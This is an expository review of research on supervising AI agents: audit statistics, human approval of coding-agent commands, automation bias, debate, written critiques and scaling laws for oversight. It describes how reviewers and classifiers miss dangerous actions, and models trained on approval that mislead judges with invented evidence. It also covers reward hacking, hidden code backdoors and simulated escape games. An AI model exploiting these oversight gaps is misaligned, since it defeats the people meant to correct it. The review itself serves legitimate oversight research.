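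Supervisors can use audits like this to learn about a common problem. A supervisor who examines 500 of 10,000 actions and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of all the actions, or 60, are bad. If the supervisor spots only half of the bad actions examined, that limit doubles to 120, so supervisors need to know their detection rate. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring it by secretly adding known errors to the work reviewers see. They also suggest comparing what reviewers catch under a normal workload with what they catch when they have plenty of time.

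Audits can deter bad actions if somebody stands to lose enough from being caught. If each bad action has a 2.5% chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than 40 times what the offender gains from it. A fine or a lost contract might be that large for a company. Nobody can sanction an AI agent or hold it answerable, as Reid and colleagues note, so the penalty has to deter the people who build or deploy it.

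A small random audit is almost useless when even one miss is unacceptable. If a single action can wipe a hospital's records, a supervisor who checks 5% of actions at random will miss it at least 95% of the time.

Choosing which actions to examine can help a great deal. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, and these include 8 of the 10 bad ones. A supervisor who examines all 400 and a random 100 of the rest will see about 8 bad actions, compared with 0.5 on average in a random sample of 500. But somebody has to sort the actions first, and a dangerous action labelled as harmless now has only about a 1% chance of review.

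Sorting actions by risk is also hard. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that people who labelled 125 agent actions by risk agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also concludes that a filter that sends a person 500 actions a day leads to worse outcomes than one that sends five, because human attention runs out. It bases this conclusion on a model of reviewer fatigue, not on observations of reviewers.

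### Requisite variety

A supervisor with unlimited time might still lack the right responses. This is the point of the *law of requisite variety*, which the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*

Here *V* is variety, the number of different possibilities measured on a logarithmic scale. *D* is the disturbances, *R* the regulator's responses and *E* the outcomes that remain. *K* is buffering, the variety that disappears without anyone responding, much as thick walls even out the temperature of a house.

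Suppose an agent can go wrong in 64 ways, each of which needs a different remedy, and the supervisor has only eight remedies. With no buffering, at least 64/8 = 8 different outcomes remain, so the supervisor can't always get the one they want. Measured in bits, 6 bits of possible failures minus 3 bits of remedies leaves at least 3 bits of variation in the outcomes.

*Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) describes a stronger version of the law of requisite variety, in which an efficient controller must be at least as complex as what it controls. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) applies the law to advanced AI, along with Conant and Ashby's theorem that every effective regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If the stronger version held for every kind of supervision, nobody could supervise a machine more complex than themselves.

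The law doesn't hold in general. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. A stop button is another exception. The law's arithmetic assumes that one response to two different faults leads to two different outcomes, but stopping a delivery robot on an empty pavement has much the same result whatever the fault, though this isn't true of stopping an aircraft's engines in flight.

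The supervisor can also restrict what the machine may do. If removing the agent's access to payments, customer records and outside email leaves only eight ways to go wrong, the supervisor's eight remedies are enough. Software can enforce such limits on every action without waiting for a person. *The CASE Framework* (2026) cites practitioners who favour having machines deal with the variety while people set the limits and answer for the consequences.

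But restrictions make the agent less useful. Reid and colleagues observe that companies often get an agent approved by limiting what it can do until a conventional risk assessment can cover it, which mostly leaves narrow, procedural tasks. Some agents can also find new tools or follow links from other agents while they run, so a limit that was complete when it was set may have a gap within days.

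A supervisor may have enough responses but not use them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists requisite variety among the conditions for being in control. Its version of requisite variety includes how often and how quickly someone can intervene, and whether they will use the power they have. By that standard, a reviewer who approves every proposal has only one response, even with a "reject" button on the screen.

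## Experiments on people approving machine actions and recommendations

Several experiments have measured how often people reject a machine's action or recommendation when they should. In the largest, people reviewed a coding agent's actions one at a time. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and can show a permission prompt before it runs a command on the developer's computer.

### One dangerous command

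Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. Anthropic makes the Claude AI models and sells Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on them. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approval did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.)

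Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic compared them with the classifier in its "auto mode", a program that decides whether to run or block each command without asking a person. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second opinion would have been most useful. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, just six more than the classifier stopped alone.

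Testers also did worse as a session went on. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers had little to lose, since the files weren't theirs. Developers might check a command more carefully if it could destroy their own work. But people who know they're being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual, and developers in ordinary use approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts.

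Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether a few careful testers would catch nearly every such command or each tester would catch one in seven. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. If people who clicked quickly tended to get through more prompts before the command appeared, part of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

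Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to support making the classifier the default. The article doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. No one had designed these commands to get past the classifier. In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research wrote attacks meant to expose the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

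These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but probably not the ranking, because the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier.

### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

Fatigue can't be the main reason the testers missed so many dangerous commands, because they missed about five in six even early in a session. Psychologists distinguish two mechanisms that could have contributed.

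*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when available evidence shows it is wrong. It can affect how a person responds to the first recommendation they see. Loss of vigilance develops over time and can occur without any recommendation. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts that people watching for a rare signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and as the watch goes on. A short break may therefore help a guard who has watched a screen for two hours, but it won't help a doctor who was swayed by the first recommendation of the day.

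In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions, chosen so that the AI's answer was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. Access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% and the share of correct answers from 27% to 9%, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. People's confidence nearly doubled. It made no difference whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. Because the advice was always wrong, the 9% doesn't measure how well people do with AI in general, but it does show how little their own doubts protected them from bad advice.

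*Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, such as a route over a closed bridge, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. Most of the experiments on approval measure errors of commission.

Even an alert reviewer can catch a smaller share of dangerous commands when they are rare. Suppose that dangerous commands look suspicious to a reviewer 80% of the time, and harmless ones 10% of the time. If half of all commands are dangerous, 89% of those that look suspicious are dangerous. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, that figure falls below 1%. After investigating dozens of false alarms, a reviewer may reasonably start to ignore their suspicions.

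Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such judgements, separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell danger from its absence) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they act). When danger is rare, people mostly have a reason to raise their criterion, while tiredness may also reduce their sensitivity. To tell a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion, researchers need to count false alarms as well as catches. We therefore can't tell from Anthropic's figures whether testers late in a session had stopped noticing danger or stopped acting on their suspicions.

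People who monitor a very reliable system check it less as its failures become rarer. Researchers call this complacency, and it overlaps somewhat with automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, traced both to how people divide their attention.

### People and AI together

A reviewer can also make a system worse by overruling it when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

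The results depended heavily on which of the two was stronger.

| Kind of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing among given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |

Chance could explain the gain for creative tasks, which is based on only 34 of the 370 results, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between creative tasks and choices.

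In one set of experiments in the collection, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people with the AI's advice were right 69% of the time. This means that in every 100 reviews, people overruled the AI wrongly about four more times than rightly. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI was again right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 90% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

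In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, much as in item-by-item review. AI has improved greatly since 2023, so more tasks now fall into the group where adding a person lowered performance. Human review can still be worthwhile, because the experiments mostly measured average accuracy. A reviewer who stops one disaster but wrongly rejects four harmless proposals lowers that average and is still well worth having. Individual results also varied enormously, and much of that variation is unexplained.

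### What explanations do

An explanation might help a reviewer see where the machine went wrong, or it might make a wrong answer more convincing. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment led from Harvard Business School, tested this on real decisions at MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. The researchers asked 228 people, 72 of them experts, to screen 48 submissions to a 2024 challenge on health equity. Some worked alone, some saw a "pass" or "fail" recommendation from the AI model GPT-4, and some also saw its reasons.

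Screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission. When the AI recommended failing one on factual grounds, giving reasons made no difference to how often screeners followed it. When the grounds were a matter of opinion, they followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. Experts were no less affected than the others. Screeners who clicked around more after a factual "fail" recommendation were more likely to overrule it, although someone who already disagreed might click more to find support for their view.

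Explanations therefore increased deference, at least where nobody could look up the answer, but they didn't improve the decisions. A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that people screened better with either kind of AI help than alone, but that giving reasons added no further improvement. It also found some evidence that the reasons led screeners to reject more of the unconventional submissions with high potential.

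In another experiment, Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues found that people caught 16.2% of an AI model's mistakes when it explained its answers, and 37.5% when it gave only its own estimate of how likely each answer was to be right, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The first version of the paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". The revised version keeps the figures but reports that differences this large among the four kinds of support would arise by chance 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. It concludes that no single kind works best for every task.

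Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, neither explanations nor confidence figures made a reliable difference. One reason may be that some explanations are easier to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. A useful explanation is then a bit like a certificate, because it gives the person something to check. A driver can verify "this route avoids Mill Bridge, which is closed" but not "this route offers the best balance of speed and comfort."

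### Too many options, too little time or too little reason to look

The reviewers usually had one proposal in front of them, so having too many options can't explain most of these failures. Anthropic's testers only needed to read a single command, without working out whether the agent had passed over a safer one.

Time pressure can make people's errors larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, wrong advice moved an expert from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. The rate was about the same under time pressure, but the experts' errors were larger.

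Very short deadlines also change how people check a machine's work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found it frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look at borderline cases or where the AI was likely to be wrong.

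People who can take as long as they like still miss a lot. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic tests didn't detect. In two others, the tests failed visibly, and in the remaining two, the code was correct. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and let them decide when to move on.

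Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. After 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each of the 43 failures occurred.

| What happened | Defects left in the code |
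|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic tests alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work might not. Most participants made some effort to check, but many didn't know what to check for. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%.

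Even motivated reviewers may also lack the information to judge a proposal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

Still, there is good evidence that many reviewers have too little reason to check the AI's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's labels and were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine that did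 used online workers with no stake in the answer. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people followed the bad advice less and got more answers right. They also said "I don't know" more often, but far less often than people without AI, so incentives solve only part of the problem.

Rare errors make the incentive problem worse. Suppose checking a proposal takes a dollar's worth of effort and always reveals an error if there is one, and the reviewer gets a bonus only for finding an error. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus must be at least $10 if one proposal in ten is bad, and at least $1,000 if one in 1,000 is. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A company might then rationally choose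 a less reliable system because its reviewers would stay more engaged.

When people fail to catch problems in short approval prompts, the main cause is probably that they have too little reason to look. Lack of time matters more when they have to keep up with a queue. When the work is as complicated as a program, even a well-paid reviewer with plenty of time needs to know where the errors are likely to be.

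### Judging first

One remedy for automation bias is to have people make their own decision before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI when they see its decision before making their own. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance.

Judging first doesn't remove the problem. The pathology experts made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, but they still abandoned 38 correct judgements after seeing its advice and corrected only 29 wrong ones. The 7% rate understates the risk, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Measuring how much judging first helped would require comparing these experts with others who saw the advice straight away.

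This remedy has an unusual advantage for a supervisor who wants to know what a search passed over, because a person who decides first may think of an option the machine never displayed. It also means doing much of the work twice. A radiologist may have time to do that for each scan, but the dispatcher with 1,800 routes an hour doesn't.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Another approach is to ask people less often. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. This should help most with loss of vigilance. If the number of prompts caused the decline in detection in Anthropic's study, keeping sessions short would raise detection from about 5% to about 17%, but reviewers would still let through about five in six dangerous commands.

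In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) directly tested the effect of fewer prompts. A group of 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions over a day of email and travel. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

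| How people supervised | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 60% |
| An AI model approved some actions and passed on the rest | 10 | 54% |
| Wrote rules beforehand | 10.9 | 40% |

The AI model forwarded all seven unrequested actions for approval, so people in that group had the same chances to block them as people who saw everything. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, but blocked no more of these actions. The decisions took only a couple of minutes in total, which is too short for much fatigue to develop, so fewer prompts might help more over a working day.

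The rules did worst, even though people had time to think about them. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, which put off the decision until the action came up. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them, while people who were asked about every action approved 40%. Perhaps setting rules made them feel safer than they were. Yan recruited some of this group separately, after random assignment had ended, so the groups may also have differed from the start.

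Some of these approvals are matters of taste. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few people would mind. Reviewers were stricter about posting publicly that the user was travelling. Of those who saw every action, 79% blocked the post.

Larger decisions may hold people's attention better than small ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission prompts, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A good plan doesn't guarantee good actions. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who wrongly rely on an agent's plan to predict what it will do.

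### Planted errors

Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors to measure how well reviewers detect them. This might also improve detection, if reviewers learn afterwards which ones they missed. Planting errors makes them less rare and gives people a reason to look. A bonus for every planted error caught would also pay out far more often than a bonus for real errors alone.

The best evidence on the effect of feedback comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who showed participants their results after the first three tasks. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before seeing their results and 51% afterward. They were about as likely as before to do some extra checking, but their checks were better aimed. One participant recalled suspecting "a trap in the questions" after seeing the results. The study had no group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

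Seeing an error may also keep people alert only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. But the second group had only six people, and across the whole experiment participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). If the effect does fade after a single correct item, an organisation would have to plant errors in a large share of the work to keep its reviewers alert, and they would spend much of their day catching planted errors.

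Planting 100 errors can be enough to show a manager that an approval step catches few of them. If reviewers catch 14, their true detection rate is probably between about 9% and 22%.

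## Experiments on judging stronger models with help

The reviewers in most of those experiments had to find the errors on their own. *Scalable oversight* means helping people judge work they couldn't judge alone, usually by using other AI systems. In a typical experiment, a judge who lacks time or knowledge decides whether a stronger system's answer is right. The researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often the judge finds it with and without help. They may give the judge only a few minutes, hide a text that the stronger system can read, or ask about an unfamiliar subject. Many researchers use a weaker AI model as the judge because that costs much less than paying people.

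### Judges without help

A judge's mistakes matter more when developers train a model on the judge's approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, which would have taken more than a quarter of an hour to read in full at normal speed. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each short program.

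After training, people approved more of the answers, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Answers judged | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (model trained on ratings of similar answers) | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions (model trained on general preferences) | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
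| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the worst case, people's judgments were less accurate than chance. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and tested them slightly more, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. But the model's faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests that people wrote, and its wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence. This is the selection effect again, because training on approval selects for whatever reviewers overrate. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

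Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these figures in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit, may explain much of the result. They fixed the bugs for one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. The size of the increases therefore deserves little weight. The error rates from before training were already high, and they are probably more reliable because they depend only on people judging the answers in front of them.

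*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate support. Training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language more common. This is weaker evidence than a count of reviewers' mistakes would be.

### Debate over a hidden text

Judges do much better when they hear two well-informed opponents argue than when they question a single adviser, at least if they can't see the evidence directly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested the debate game that Irving and colleagues had proposed, using questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which software had checked against the text. Other judges instead questioned one adviser, who argued for the wrong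 answer half the time.

Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team, but some sessions used GPT-4 instead. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with only AI debaters. All the judges in this table were people.

| Experiment | Who argued | Judge alone | With one adviser | With a debate |
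|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate helped only when the debaters were good at it. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at lying. When GPT-4 was the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% if it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

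The debates also saved judges reading time. A debate in the second experiment ran to at most 900 words, a small fraction of a typical story. Judges got 88% of the questions right, close to the roughly 89% that people get when they can read the whole text without a time limit. Readers who had a full passage but only three minutes per answer got about 60% right before the model's training. The questions and models differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that a short, well-chosen extract can help a judge more than a long text they don't have time to read.

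Judges also stopped too early, like the people adding up sums. In debates between people, a third of the wrong verdicts came from judges who ended the session after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before the other side could respond. Judges' confidence was informative but not fully reliable. Michael and colleagues found that judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. In the experiment with AI debaters, dropping every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges got 94% of those right. A supervisor could use a rule like this to decide which cases need a longer look.

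### Searching for a persuasive argument

Khan and colleagues also used search to make their systems more persuasive. A model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most convincing one. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made it less accurate.

A simple model shows how both can happen. Suppose the judge's impression of an argument is its merit plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Arguments for the right answer have a merit of 1, and those for the wrong answer have a merit of 0. A judge with one adviser accepts the adviser's answer if their impression of the argument is above 0.5. A judge with two opposed advisers picks the answer whose argument impresses them more.

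| Set-up | One version of each argument | Best of 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 69% right | 50% right |
| Two opposed advisers | 76% right | 91% right |

A lone adviser with 16 tries can nearly always find a version of its argument that meets the judge's fixed standard, whichever answer it supports. In a debate, both sides gain equally from the search, so the difference in merit between their answers remains. The best of 16 versions also varies less in quality than a single version, so luck is less likely to decide the result.

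A judge who knew how widely the lone adviser had searched could set a higher standard and be right about 83% of the time. A debate needs no such adjustment as long as both sides search equally hard. If the wrong side picks the best of 16 versions and the correct side writes only one, the judge is right 25% of the time.

### Debate when nothing is hidden

In the story experiments, the debaters' advantage was private access to a text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added questions in mathematics, logic, science and other subjects where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. All the judges were AI models. When the text was hidden from the judge, debate again beat answering alone for all but the weakest judge, although judges that could read the text did better still. When nothing was hidden, judges weaker than the debaters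 gained little or nothing from debate. Accuracy also changed little when debaters picked the best of four versions of each argument.

Kenton and colleagues found a clearer benefit from debate when the stronger model chose which answer to defend, as it would in real use. Judges who heard a lone adviser were about equally convinced whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Judges who heard a debate were much better at rejecting wrong answers, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

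Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected 507 judgements about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a specific claim, and neither had a text that the participants couldn't see. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after the debate. With one adviser instead of a debate, it went from 51% to 49%.

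This shows that debate can correct people's mistakes without any hidden evidence. But the group started below chance, and with only about 90 people, 58% isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. The two groups' final scores are also close enough that chance could explain the gap. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups who had read the same debate, giving more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

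*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller benefit on claims about COVID-19, where many judges already had firm views. The judges' accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after they heard from one adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people who could see the output of an AI system they knew was usually right, and concludes that it is difficult to give such judges useful help.

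Replacing the human judge with a weaker model doesn't reliably work. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both judges already knew most of the answers, so they were not very weak. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

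Most of these experiments used models that had already been trained, but the original proposal was to train models by debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Carro and colleagues do this with AI judges. One model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies. They describe their results as the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking means earning high scores without doing the task properly. They also cite a study in which training against a weaker AI judge made models better at mathematics but taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

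### Written critiques

A simpler form of help is to have one model point out possible errors in another's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to do this for code written by ChatGPT. To know where the errors were, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

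CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The contractors made fewer comments than the model and often didn't know the software library involved.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. Other contractors preferred the assisted reviews more than 60% of the time. But people with CriticGPT were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. They mainly helped by removing trivial complaints and bugs that the model had invented, though their reviews still contained more of these than reviews by unassisted people.

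The model also flagged some ChatGPT training examples that a person had rated "flawless". Contractors who saw its critiques agreed that 24% of the flagged answers had a substantial problem. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they found similarly serious problems in only 6%. The model chose the answers in the first group, so the difference reflects its skill at picking suspicious answers as well as any help from the critiques.

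A critic that raises more points catches more bugs and also sends people after more false ones. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI reviewer and a rule for when a comment is worth making. If *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, its expected value is

*p* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking it) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm)

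Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is worth showing if it is more than 21% likely to be right. If a correct comment saves only ten minutes, the threshold rises to 75%. A reviewer built on this rule is designed to leave some real bugs unmentioned, because people would otherwise stop reading its comments.

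The newer reviewer can read the whole codebase and run the code. Trębacz and colleagues point out that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few targeted checks. In their tests, the reviewer found a large share of the serious known bugs with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. This is encouraging for supervising fast searchers, but the test included only bugs that people had already identified. With less computing, the reviewer's performance also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may well overlook the same things.

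### Breaking a task into parts

A judge who can't assess a whole answer may be able to assess pieces of it, an approach called *task decomposition*. For example, 20 people could check a 20-page contract, one page each, in the time one person needs for a single page. One version, iterated amplification, combines answers to easier questions into a training signal for a hard one, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains.

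Small error rates add up, however. If each person is right about their page 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all 20 are right only 36% of the time. Having three people vote on each page would raise this to 86%, but would take three times as many people. Voting doesn't help with errors that can only be seen by comparing pages. If page 3 promises delivery in March and page 17 forbids deliveries before June, both pages look fine on their own. OpenAI acknowledged a related limit in its work on critiques, which dealt with errors that a critic can point out in one place.

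Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on decomposition, debate and similar aids hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Success with ordinary mistakes doesn't show how well decomposition would work on an answer chosen because it looked right. In the contract example, a system trained on the approval of reviewers who each see one page could learn to make errors that show up only when pages are compared.

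### Supervision across a gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful supervision falls as the supervised system gets stronger. Every player in their experiments was an AI model. They scored ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two players' ratings differ by *d* points, the weaker one should win a share of games equal to

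1/(1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>)

A gap of 400 points gives the weaker player one win in 11, or 9%.

Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They had the models play four games against each other and gave each model two more ratings per game, one as the supervisor and one as the player trying to evade supervision. They then fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role, and used those lines to calculate the supervisor's chances of winning.

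| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate appears far ahead mainly because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. At 51.7%, a judge this much weaker than the debaters does hardly better than random guessing.

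Greater ability also helped different sides in different settings. Stronger judges did better at debate, but stronger debaters as a group didn't, since they were arguing against each other. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker much more than the supervisor, because stronger attackers more often produced a hidden fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot. In Mafia and Wargames, supervisors gained more from ability than their opponents but started from a weak position.

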